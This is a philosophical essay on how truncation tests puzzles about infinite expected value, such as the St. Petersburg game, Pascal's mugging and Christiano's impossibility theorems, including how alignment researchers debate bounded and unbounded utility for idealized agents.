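One can test how much of a puzzle is due to infinity by truncating it, or ending it after a fixed number of steps. If the problem disappears, it may come only from how the theory handles infinite quantities. If it remains, the theory has a problem in the kind of case it was built for.

### Puzzles that truncation removes

Suppose the bank in the St. Petersburg game can pay at most 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion. The first 39 tosses each add $1 to the expected payoff, as before. There is a 1/2^39 chance that none of them lands heads, in which case the player gets everything the bank has. This adds 2^40/2^39, or $2, so the expected payoff is $41. *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) does the same calculation for a bank with 2^25 dollars, about $34 million, and gets $26.

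Each doubling of the bank's funds adds only a dollar to the game's expected value, so the bank's exact wealth hardly matters. Even if the bank had 2^266 dollars, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, the expected value would be only $267.

The Pasadena game also has a definite value when it is cut off. If it stops after ten tosses, the terms add up to about 0.65 in any order, and if it stops after eleven, about 0.74. But the value depends on how the game is cut off. If the player owes nothing for losses after toss 10, while the bank still pays for wins up to toss 40, the game is worth about 1.34. So every finite version has a value, but these values don't settle what the endless game is worth.

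Suppose instead that Satan cuts the apple into 1,000 pieces, and Eve has to leave the Garden only if she takes more than 100. Taking a piece no longer dominates refusing it, because if she takes exactly 100 others, adding that piece means she has to leave. Her best plan is to take exactly 100. She can follow this plan even if she chooses one piece at a time and cannot bind herself, because once she has 100 pieces she has a strong reason to refuse the next, whereas in the infinite version she never has such a reason.

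If Eve does not know the limit, she faces an ordinary risk. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Each piece of apple after the first then raises her chance of having to leave by one in a thousand, and she has to decide whether the piece is worth the added risk.

McGee's argument also fails when the series of bets is finite, because no later bet cancels the last win. Limiting the St. Petersburg game removes the unlimited price, but maximizing expected value can still mean giving up a great deal for a tiny chance of something enormous. The price of $41 is modest only because the bank's funds are modest. If the game instead stops after a million tosses, it is worth $1 million to someone who values every dollar equally, although the chance of winning more than that is 1 in 524,288.

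### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging isolates this remaining part. Yudkowsky named the puzzle in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it as a dialogue in which a mugger without a weapon promises Blaise Pascal a reward for his wallet. Whenever Pascal says that the reward is too unlikely, the mugger promises a larger one. Pascal hands over the wallet when the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

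Pascal is offered a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange for his wallet. If losing the wallet is as bad for him as losing one happy day, he should hand it over as long as his credence in the offer is above 1 in 10^18. There are only two outcomes and the prize is finite, so there is nothing to truncate.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why Pascal's credence should fall as the promise grows, as the dogmatic solution requires. Very few people could decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so the prior probability that any particular person can do so should be correspondingly low. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who reasons this way would have to reject any theory on which we can affect vast numbers of people, even if the evidence for it seemed overwhelming.

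### A chain of trades

Doubting the mugger does not resolve cases where the probabilities are given. In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that one for a ticket that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on.

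| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99 and looks like an obvious improvement. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

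This example shows why a theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A theory is timid if, for any percentage, however small, there is some chance of some payoff such that no finite payoff would make up for reducing that chance by that percentage.

If a theory is not timid, there is some percentage cut in the probability of winning, perhaps much smaller than 0.1 percent, for which the devil can always find a prize that makes the next trade an improvement. With enough trades, he can bring the probability below any given level. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, so it is reckless.

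The argument works even if tenfold growth in the prizes is not enough to keep a person trading. If every tenfold increase in years adds one unit of utility, a person should stop after about a thousand trades, but the devil can keep that person trading by offering prizes that grow faster, which is how Menger replied to Bernoulli. The argument also works without expected utility theory. If small probabilities count for less, as in Buchak's theory, a large enough prize still makes up for the reduced weight, unless utility is bounded or some probabilities count for nothing.

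Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the drawbacks of timidity and recklessness. They do not examine non-transitivity in depth because other philosophers have discussed it at length.

### The costs of timidity

Suppose that, on a timid theory, a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives. A rescue machine has a 10 per cent chance of being switched on, and if it is, it saves 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, but the new machine has a 1 per cent failure rate and saves only 999 when it fails. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. If switched on, each design almost certainly saves ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst it saves one fewer. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change seems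 to be an improvement, but on the timid theory the last design is no better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that timidity can also make distant events matter. If a theory is timid because it sets an upper limit on value, the importance of helping a billion people in extreme poverty could depend on how much good has already happened in other galaxies. That distant good seems as irrelevant as the welfare of the ancient Egyptians in Parfit's example.

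An upper limit also does not prevent people from betting on very unlikely possibilities. Suppose a near-perfect society seems to have had an excellent history, but historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone if the official history is true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy may therefore have the higher expected value, even though it would almost certainly help nobody.

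One could instead be timid by ignoring small probabilities. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shuffled pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, each extremely improbable, and one of them is certain to come up. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule called *tail discounting*, which ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small fixed amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. This rule avoids the problem with the cards, but it gives strange results near the cut-off. A chance of improving 10^80 lives that falls just below the cut-off is no better than a chance of improving one life that falls just above it.

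### The costs of recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless theories conflict with dominance. For any payoff x₀, a reckless theory implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. There is then a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A gamble can then pay x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on without end.

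This gamble is at least as good as a 1/2^n chance of xₙ and nothing otherwise, because its outcome is never worse. It is therefore better than getting xₙ₋₁ for certain. Since this is true for every n, the gamble is better than each of its outcomes. A prospect that is better than every possible outcome of another prospect should be better than that prospect, which implies that the gamble is better than itself.

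Their other argument is that a reckless theory must be *infinity-obsessed*, meaning it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff. Suppose someone can have either a thousand years of happy life for certain or a one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily for ever. A reckless theory implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of some large but finite number of happy years is better than the certain thousand. The same chance of living happily for ever is at least as good as that, so it is also better than the certain thousand.

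Infinity obsession is more extreme than recklessness. A reckless person will give up on any particular finite prize if its probability falls low enough, but an infinity-obsessed person will give up on an infinite prize only if its probability falls to zero. Given a weak form of the sure-thing principle, infinity obsession also implies that the slightest increase in the chance of an infinite payoff is worth any finite sacrifice.

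This may make little difference to everyday choices. Someone deciding between cake and ice cream could reasonably think both are equally likely to lead to an infinite payoff, so that these possibilities cancel out. But Beckstead and Thomas do not think we can rely on this in every foreseeable case.

Both of these arguments involve infinity. The first needs an endless gamble, because if the gamble stopped after N steps, its largest prize, x_N, would be better than the gamble itself. The second uses an infinite payoff. A defender of recklessness who distrusts all arguments from infinity could disregard both, but would still have to accept the last ticket in the chain of trades.

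### What a finite version adds

A finite version is harder to dismiss because it rules out several replies. The devil's last ticket has two outcomes with known probabilities, so its expected utility is a simple product and does not depend on the order of the terms. Any failure of the theory here cannot be blamed on taking a limit too early or on requiring the agent to make infinitely many choices.

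One could still object that 10^50,000 years is as far beyond human experience as eternity, so the theory should not have to cover it. Smaller numbers can avoid this objection. Someone who values every year equally should prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,100 years to one year for certain, because the gamble gives 1.1 expected years. But this example tests only the assumption that every year is equally valuable. A person can reject the gamble because extra years add less and less utility, even if total utility has no upper limit. Choices among moderate prizes cannot distinguish unbounded utility from utility with a very high limit, so any finite argument against unbounded utility itself has to use enormous numbers.

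A theory may still be at fault when the infinite case has no troubling finite version. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, explain why statisticians use models with an infinite average even though the amount of money in the world is finite. In many of these models, the probability of a loss greater than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α, and the average loss is infinite if α is 1 or less. They report estimates of α of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyber risks, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. An analyst can make the average finite by setting a maximum loss, but they warn that this may give varying or misleading results.

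For example, suppose α is 0.7 and the smallest possible loss is 1 unit. If no loss can exceed a million units, the average loss is about 208 units. If the maximum is a billion, the average is about 1,668. In the St. Petersburg game, by contrast, giving the bank about a thousand times as much money raises the price by only $10. Truncation is a good answer when the exact cut-off makes little difference. When it makes a large difference and nobody knows where it should be, the finite model's answer depends on an arbitrary choice of cut-off.

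A finite version may also leave out the case that matters. Pareto and impartiality do not conflict in a finite population, but this is little help if the universe actually contains infinitely many people. Russell and Isaacs object more generally to restricting attention to bounded utility for mathematical convenience. They want to know which preferences are rational, and they think artificially limiting the possibilities does not help answer that question.

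### What people pay

An experiment at Duke University tested whether people value finite games differently from the endless one. It used a version that pays $1 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Twenty students received $5 or $10 and, a week later, bid to play a real game. The experimenters drew a price at random, and any student who had bid more than that price paid it and played. This procedure gives people a reason to bid what they think the game is worth. The median bid was $1.75.

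Another 220 people said what they would pay for a hypothetical game. Their answers ranged from nothing to $50,000, with a median of $1.50. Most of this group had volunteered for surveys after reading a newspaper article, so they may not be typical.

Respondents also considered hypothetical games that ended once the prize reached a maximum.

| Maximum flips | Largest prize | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
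| 3 | $8 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $32 | $3.50 |
| 8 | $256 | $5.00 |
| 10 | $1,024 | $6.00 |
| 15 | $32,768 | $8.50 |

The median bid was $1.50 or $2 in every case and did not rise with the expected payoff. The experimenters thought people were estimating the median payoff, which lies between $1 and $2 in all these games. They also argued there is no paradox because the endless game has no defined expected value. But the truncated games do have defined expected values, so this argument does not explain the low bids for them.

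Cox and colleagues ran finite games for real money at the University of Magdeburg in 2007. Thirty subjects decided whether to spend their own money to play each of nine games, and the experimenters then chose one of each subject's decisions at random to carry out. A game with up to N coin tosses paid 2^n euros if heads first came on toss n, and nothing if heads never came. Its expected payoff was N euros, and its price was 25 cents less.

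| Maximum tosses | Price | Subjects who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | 87% |
| 2 | €1.75 | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | €3.75 | 63% |
| 5 | €4.75 | 53% |
| 6 | €5.75 | 43% |
| 7 | €6.75 | 27% |
| 8 | €7.75 | 20% |
| 9 | €8.75 | 17% |

Someone who maximised expected money would have accepted all nine games, but 26 of the 30 subjects refused at least one. These refusals may be consistent with expected utility theory, because a person might refuse if each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. They are harder to reconcile with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, because more than half of the subjects refused the game with up to six tosses, and a person with logarithmic utility would refuse it only if they owned less than about €155 in total. The sample was small, and some refusals may have been mistakes. The estimated share of subjects who were clearly not neutral towards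 risk ranges from 48 to 77 per cent, depending on how the statistical model treats errors.

Perhaps people ignore the least likely prizes. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon recommended ignoring any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. Under this rule, only the first thirteen tosses of the St. Petersburg game count. The Duke version would then be worth $6.50, which is still much more than most people offered. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer (2010) ran an experiment to look for the level below which people ignore a probability.

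A later study counts against this explanation. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues offered fifteen students games with losses in place of prizes. A student who agreed to play a game with up to N tosses received N euros and then lost 2^n euros if heads first came on toss n. If people ignore small probabilities, the students should have preferred the longer games, which paid more at the start and added only very unlikely losses. Instead, the students refused them more often.

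The same study replaced money with time spent waiting in a laboratory cabin without a phone or a book. When 36 students chose between simple gambles over waiting times, 27 preferred to take risks. Two other groups of 25 could play a game that reduced their wait by N minutes but then added 2^n minutes if heads first came on toss n. Students who like risk should have accepted all of these games, but acceptance fell as N increased. The groups were small, and the experimenters had not measured the risk attitudes of the students who played. Even so, ignoring small probabilities is unlikely to explain the results for gains, losses and waiting times together.

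### Can these intuitions support a reductio?

Russell and Isaacs find it counterintuitive to pay a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward, but they distrust the intuition. They cite an experiment in which one group was asked what they would pay to save 2,000 birds and another was asked about 20,000. The amounts did not differ between the groups, an effect psychologists call *scope neglect*. If people react the same way to ten times as many birds, their reaction to a gamble over 10^80 lives probably does not reflect how many lives are at stake. Russell and Isaacs add that people care more about losing something than about missing an equal gain, which would make the price of a ticket seem more important than the prize.

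Beckstead and Thomas also think there may be a way to explain away the intuition against recklessness. In real life, someone who hears about a tiny chance of an enormous benefit has good reason to suspect a mistake or a trick. People may bring this suspicion to imaginary cases even when the description rules out both.

In the Duke results, the median bid hardly changed when the largest prize rose from $8 to $32,768, or when there was no limit, which looks like scope neglect. Because people bid about the same in the finite games, an infinite expected value cannot explain their low bids. The bids are therefore weak evidence that expected utility theory goes wrong specifically in the infinite case. People may care too little about large prizes, or valuing every dollar equally may already have been a mistake in the finite games.

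A defender of the objection could reply that we test every theory of rational choice by our judgements about cases. Dominance and the sure-thing principle seem compelling partly because of such judgements, so someone who dismissed all intuitions would have no reason to accept expected utility theory either. This seems right, but scope neglect does not undermine all intuitions equally. We can judge that the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game just by seeing that it always pays one unit more. But to judge that the St. Petersburg game is not worth a million dollars, we need some sense of how much its largest prizes are worth, which people seem to judge poorly.

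For the same reason, the series of rescue machines is better evidence against timidity than a low bid is against recklessness. At each step, we only have to judge whether to save one fewer person in a rare failure in order to save ten times as many the rest of the time.

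## How alignment researchers have used arguments from infinity

A person who finds the price of the St. Petersburg game absurd can refuse to pay it, but an artificial agent built to maximise expected utility would act on the result of its calculation, and would have no basis for choosing if there was no result. This is one reason the puzzles interest researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. These researchers disagree about what the puzzles show, partly because they disagree about which hypotheses an agent may rule out.

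### A hidden division by zero

In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky (2008) recommends treating paradoxes about probability and rational choice like the well-known false proof that 2 equals 1. Let a = b. Then a² − b² = ab − b², so (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, or 2b = b, so 2 = 1. The mistake is to cancel a − b, which is zero, and nobody doubts algebra because of it. Similarly, the mathematics of probability and rational choice has survived many apparent contradictions, so a new one probably contains an illegal step. Yudkowsky thinks this step is usually the use of an infinity that nobody has constructed as the limit of a finite calculation, which Jaynes's rule forbids.

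Yudkowsky's example is Jaynes's grid, where someone picks two positive integers, i and j, and we want the probability that i is less than j. He starts with a finite grid on which i runs from 1 to 5 and j from 1 to 7. As j goes from 1 to 7, the chance that i is less than j is 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5, 1 and 1, which averages 4/7. As i goes from 1 to 5, the chance is 6/7, 5/7, 4/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which also averages 4/7.

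If i and j have no upper limit, the two averages no longer agree. As in Jaynes's version, the event looks impossible for every j but certain for every i. On a large finite grid with M values of i and N values of j, the probability depends on the grid's shape. Yudkowsky says it approaches M/N, but that can't be right, because a large square grid would then give 1 instead of 1/2.

The comparison with algebra works well here because we can point to the illegal step, which is assuming that all positive integers are equally likely. But someone who accepts a fair lottery over the integers, as Gabriel did, would deny that this step is illegal.

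Yudkowsky's usual reply to arguments from infinity is that he never encounters an infinity, but he makes an exception for McGee's endless series of bets. He can imagine a universe in which McGee really could keep raising the stakes, and he accepts that he might live in one. He argues that an agent that should accept any finite number of the bets has no particular reason to accept them all, because the value of the whole series is not the limit of the values of the finite series. He compares the bets to an offer to pay someone any whole number of dollars they name. The offer has no best answer, but this does not show that there must be a limit to how much they care about money.

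Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent Yudkowsky McGee's paper, objected in the comments. We want the value of a series of bets to equal the sum of their separate values because choosing each bet by its expected value then leads to a good overall plan. Krishnaswami thought that an agent that accepts McGee's book as rational has given up this reason for maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky answered that bounding utility would give the agent the wrong values, since it would at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger prize. He also thought a bound would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent's utility can never exceed the value of $1, and it is offered 50 cents today, 75 cents if it waits until tomorrow, 87.5 cents if it waits another day, and so on. Waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

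This is a fair reply to Krishnaswami, but Yudkowsky's own case for unbounded utility is weaker. He wrote that he would never decline more fun, however much he could have. Readers pointed out that this can also be true of someone with a bounded utility function. For example, 1 − e^(−x) keeps rising with the amount of fun x but never reaches 1. Bounded and unbounded utility functions of this kind lead to different choices only when an agent has to risk something to get more.

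### Christiano's proof

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, treats the breakdown as a proof that unbounded utility conflicts with basic principles of choice. His first theorem shows that no preferences satisfy all three of these principles:

- *Antisymmetry*: no gamble is both better and worse than another.
- *Unbounded Utilities*: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that an even chance of the next outcome or some fixed baseline is better than getting the current outcome for certain.
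- *Dominance*: if we replace every prize in a lottery with a better one, the lottery improves, even if it has infinitely many prizes.

Suppose the baseline is no extra life, the outcomes are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on extra years of happy life, and every year is equally valuable. A lottery offers the prizes in the second column of this table, and someone replaces each prize with the gamble in the third column.

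| Probability | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Nothing | Even chance of nothing or 1 year |
| 1/4 | 1 year | Even chance of nothing or 3 years |
| 1/8 | 3 years | Even chance of nothing or 9 years |
| 1/16 | 9 years | Even chance of nothing or 27 years |

Each replacement is better than the original prize, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new chance of 1 year is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the same as before. The chance of 3 years is still 1/8, and so on. The chance of nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which is still 1/2. The lottery has not changed, so it is better than itself. This could not happen if there were a largest prize, because no better replacement for it would exist.

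Christiano's proof does not assume that a utility function exists, that the agent can compare every pair of gambles, or that its preferences are transitive. As he acknowledges, it is very similar to an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Dominance is closely related to Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Goodsell rejects, so someone with unbounded utility could likewise reject Dominance.

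Christiano's second theorem makes this response harder to defend. It replaces Dominance with a weaker principle, on which a lottery is better than a particular outcome if all of its prizes are better than that outcome, and worse if they are all worse. The prizes may themselves be lotteries. The theorem also assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gains 1 if this happens on the first toss, loses 3 if on the second, gains 9 if on the third, loses 27 if on the fourth, and so on. We can treat this game as a lottery over pairs of tosses: 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 5 or 6, and so on. The earlier toss in each pair is twice as likely to end the game, so the pairs have expected values of −1/3, −3, −27 and so on. Every pair is worse than nothing, so the game is worse than nothing. But we can also leave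 the first toss on its own and pair 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. The expected values are then 1, 1, 9, 81 and so on. These are all better than nothing, so the game is also better than nothing.

One reader suspected that the proofs work by rearranging an infinite sum that doesn't converge, which can produce almost any answer, as in the Pasadena game. Christiano replied that he regroups only probabilities. These are never negative and add up to 1, so their order makes no difference. His reply seems right, because the proof never calculates an expected utility, which is what the Pasadena game lacks.

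### Giving up probability

Christiano thinks the easiest response is to reject unbounded utility. But unbounded utility is a claim about what someone wants, and he doubts that people can change what they want because of a theorem. For anyone still committed to unbounded utility, he suggests giving up probability as a way of representing uncertainty, along with the idea of ranking lotteries. People would still have preferences about uncertain situations, but we would need a different theory to describe them.

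Suppose a traveller thinks X and Y are equally likely. If X is true, the traveller will end up in Athens or Berlin with equal probability, and if Y is true, in Athens or Cairo with equal probability. Ordinary decision theory reduces this to a 1/2 chance of Athens, a 1/4 chance of Berlin and a 1/4 chance of Cairo. Without that reduction, the traveller could care about how the uncertainty is arranged as well as how likely each city is. Giving up the reduction would block Christiano's proofs, which treat two arrangements of the same chances as the same lottery, but he admits that this is a drastic step.

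He later became more sympathetic to giving up even the weaker form of Dominance, but he added a third theorem that makes doing so less helpful. It relies mainly on the principle that if every prize in a lottery is exactly as good as nothing, so is the lottery. Suppose the payoffs in the coin game are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, half those in Baker's alternating game. Pairing toss 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on makes every pair worth zero, so the game is worth nothing. But leaving the first toss on its own and pairing the rest gives a half chance of gaining 1, and the pairs are still worth zero, so the game is better than nothing.

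### Restricting the gambles

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, objected that unbounded utility is harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. Christiano's theorems cover preferences among all possible lotteries, but an agent may not need preferences among all of them. Garrabrant suggested starting from beliefs under which expected utility is finite, and allowing only the beliefs that an agent could reach from there with a finite amount of evidence.

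This restriction still holds after an agent learns something that had probability q, because the expected size of its utility can grow by a factor of at most 1/q and so stays finite. It also holds for any mixture of finitely many allowed gambles. Only an infinite mixture can violate it, for example one that gives a 1/2^n chance of playing a gamble worth 2^n for each positive integer n. The theorems do not apply to such mixtures because they are not allowed gambles.

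A stricter proposal allows only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano objects that an agent with unbounded utility might still face infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. Its parents' choices in raising it could affect what it does in all of them, so those choices would have infinitely many outcomes. This is a good objection to the stricter proposal but not to Garrabrant's, which allows infinitely many outcomes as long as their probabilities fall fast enough.

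Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, suggested that a good way of assigning probabilities might achieve this by itself. Hanson's reply to Pascal's mugging, often called a *leverage penalty*, does something similar. Christiano thought such a penalty might apply to claims about one person's influence, but not to claims about the size of the universe. If the universe could contain one person whose choice affects an enormous population, it could also contain an enormous population making ordinary choices like ours. In the second case, nobody has unusual influence, but just as much total value is at stake.

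He also thought that a reasonable person's beliefs already resemble a St. Petersburg game. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that a civilisation could use so little energy that it would contain more than 10^100 times as many happy lives as he otherwise expected. Less likely hypotheses about physics allow still larger populations, and he saw no point at which such hypotheses stop mattering. Soares said this shifted his view a little.

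Christiano says practical questions, rather than impossibility theorems, made him unhappy with unbounded utility. He had tried to work out how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, and how bad it would be if an unaligned AI took over the world. With utility proportional to population, he could not get coherent answers, and he found no common-sense adjustment that helped. This is one researcher's experience, and someone else might find a good adjustment, but it is a reason not to dismiss the theorems as being only about exotic games. Heavy-tailed losses pose a similar difficulty, because their average depends on a maximum that nobody knows how to set.

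### Agents that consider every computable hypothesis

Whether probabilities fall fast enough depends on how an agent assigns them. One influential idealised agent gives some probability to every *computable* hypothesis, meaning one whose predictions a computer program could calculate. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved that such an agent cannot calculate expected utilities if its utility function is computable and unbounded.

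In de Blanc's model, the environment is an unknown function. The agent enters a whole number and gets another back, and its utility depends on the number it gets. After trying finitely many inputs, it still gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. De Blanc assumes that these probabilities do not shrink too quickly. If we number all possible programs, the probability of the function that program n calculates must be no smaller than some positive number that a computer could work out from n, such as 1/2^n. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.

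The proof depends on how quickly the outputs of programs can grow. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns on a fixed input the agent has not tried, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own number p on the list and returns F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F stays above B.

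For each program that finishes, there is a hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far and predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number the program returns. The sizes of these utilities therefore grow as fast as B, while the probabilities of the hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility are then larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so the sum does not converge. This holds for every untried input, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose among them.

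The result is worse than the St. Petersburg paradox in one respect, because the problem arises without anyone offering the agent a strange game. It arises even though every hypothesis predicts a finite utility, and no finite amount of evidence removes it.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to agents that act and observe repeatedly, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and follows the plan with the highest expected utility. If such an agent has a computable utility function with no upper limit, every plan's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If the function also has no lower limit, it is undefined for every plan.

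This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc regards this as perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their friends and family rather than about the friends and family themselves. For this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written about Pascal's mugging, doubts that the proof generalises very far.

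But Kokotajlo also gives an informal argument that doesn't depend on perceptions. It uses hypotheses of the form "a genie will create an outcome worth whatever number program X returns", each only slightly more complex than X itself. If probability depends only on complexity and falls at a computable rate, the values will again grow faster than the probabilities fall. An agent that tried to compare its options anyway might end up choosing whatever such a genie would be most likely to reward. So the assumption about perceptions may matter less than the assumption that a hypothesis does not become less probable just because more is at stake.

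### Which utility functions are left

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that every expected utility is finite. Discounting is one way to bound utility. If an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, its total can never exceed 100. Without discounting, every plan has an infinite expected total. This is because some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen and then gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and this environment has positive probability whatever the agent does.

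In principle, an unbounded utility function can also have finite expected utility if it is uncomputable. De Blanc's example is an agent that values complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce its perceptions. The complexity of what program n produces grows only about as fast as log n, so expected utility is finite if the probability of program n is proportional to 1/2^n. However, the agent could not calculate its own utility, and few designers would want it to pursue complexity for its own sake.

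Even an agent with bounded utility may have no best plan, like Yudkowsky's agent that keeps waiting for a slightly larger payment. One way to avoid this is to require *upper semicontinuity*, which means that an endless course of events is never worth less than the limit of the values of the finite courses that approach it. The waiting agent violates this condition, but an agent that values T years of life at 1 − e^(−T) and eternal life at 2 satisfies it, because the value only jumps upwards at infinity.

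Bounded utility also has a practical drawback. One participant in these discussions worried that an AI might discover that the universe is much larger than expected, but decide that living longer or expanding further was not worth the effort because it had already achieved 99.999 per cent of the possible utility.

### Which hypotheses may an agent exclude?

Yudkowsky applies Jaynes's rule to calculations, not to what the world might be like. He rejects an infinite grid if nobody has said how to construct it, but he does not rule out an unbounded universe in which someone makes him infinitely many offers. He must therefore accept that a good rule for finite series of choices can fail for infinite ones, and he does not say how an agent should choose in those cases.

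Christiano goes further and says that realistic agents who think unbounded utilities are possible should also give some probability to meeting a St. Petersburg game. Garrabrant replies that an agent can avoid the problem by having beliefs that make large outcomes improbable enough. Neither theorem settles which of them is right, because the theorems are about which preferences are consistent, while Christiano and Garrabrant disagree about what it is reasonable to believe.

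De Blanc's model gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it excludes none of them. He mentions a smaller set of hypotheses as one possible solution. An agent could instead keep all the hypotheses and give lower probabilities to those with higher stakes. But his theorem implies that for this to work, some probabilities would have to fall below any positive limit that a computer could calculate from the programs, so an ordinary preference for simple hypotheses is not enough.

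Excluding only infinite outcomes would not help either, since every outcome in de Blanc's model and in Christiano's first two theorems can have finite value. The agent would have to exclude or penalise infinitely many finite hypotheses as well. Following Nick Beckstead, Kokotajlo points out that some current theories in physics imply that people could eventually create infinitely many happy lives. To exclude infinite outcomes, an agent that values happy lives without limit would have to give these theories a probability of zero, which is the dogmatic solution again.
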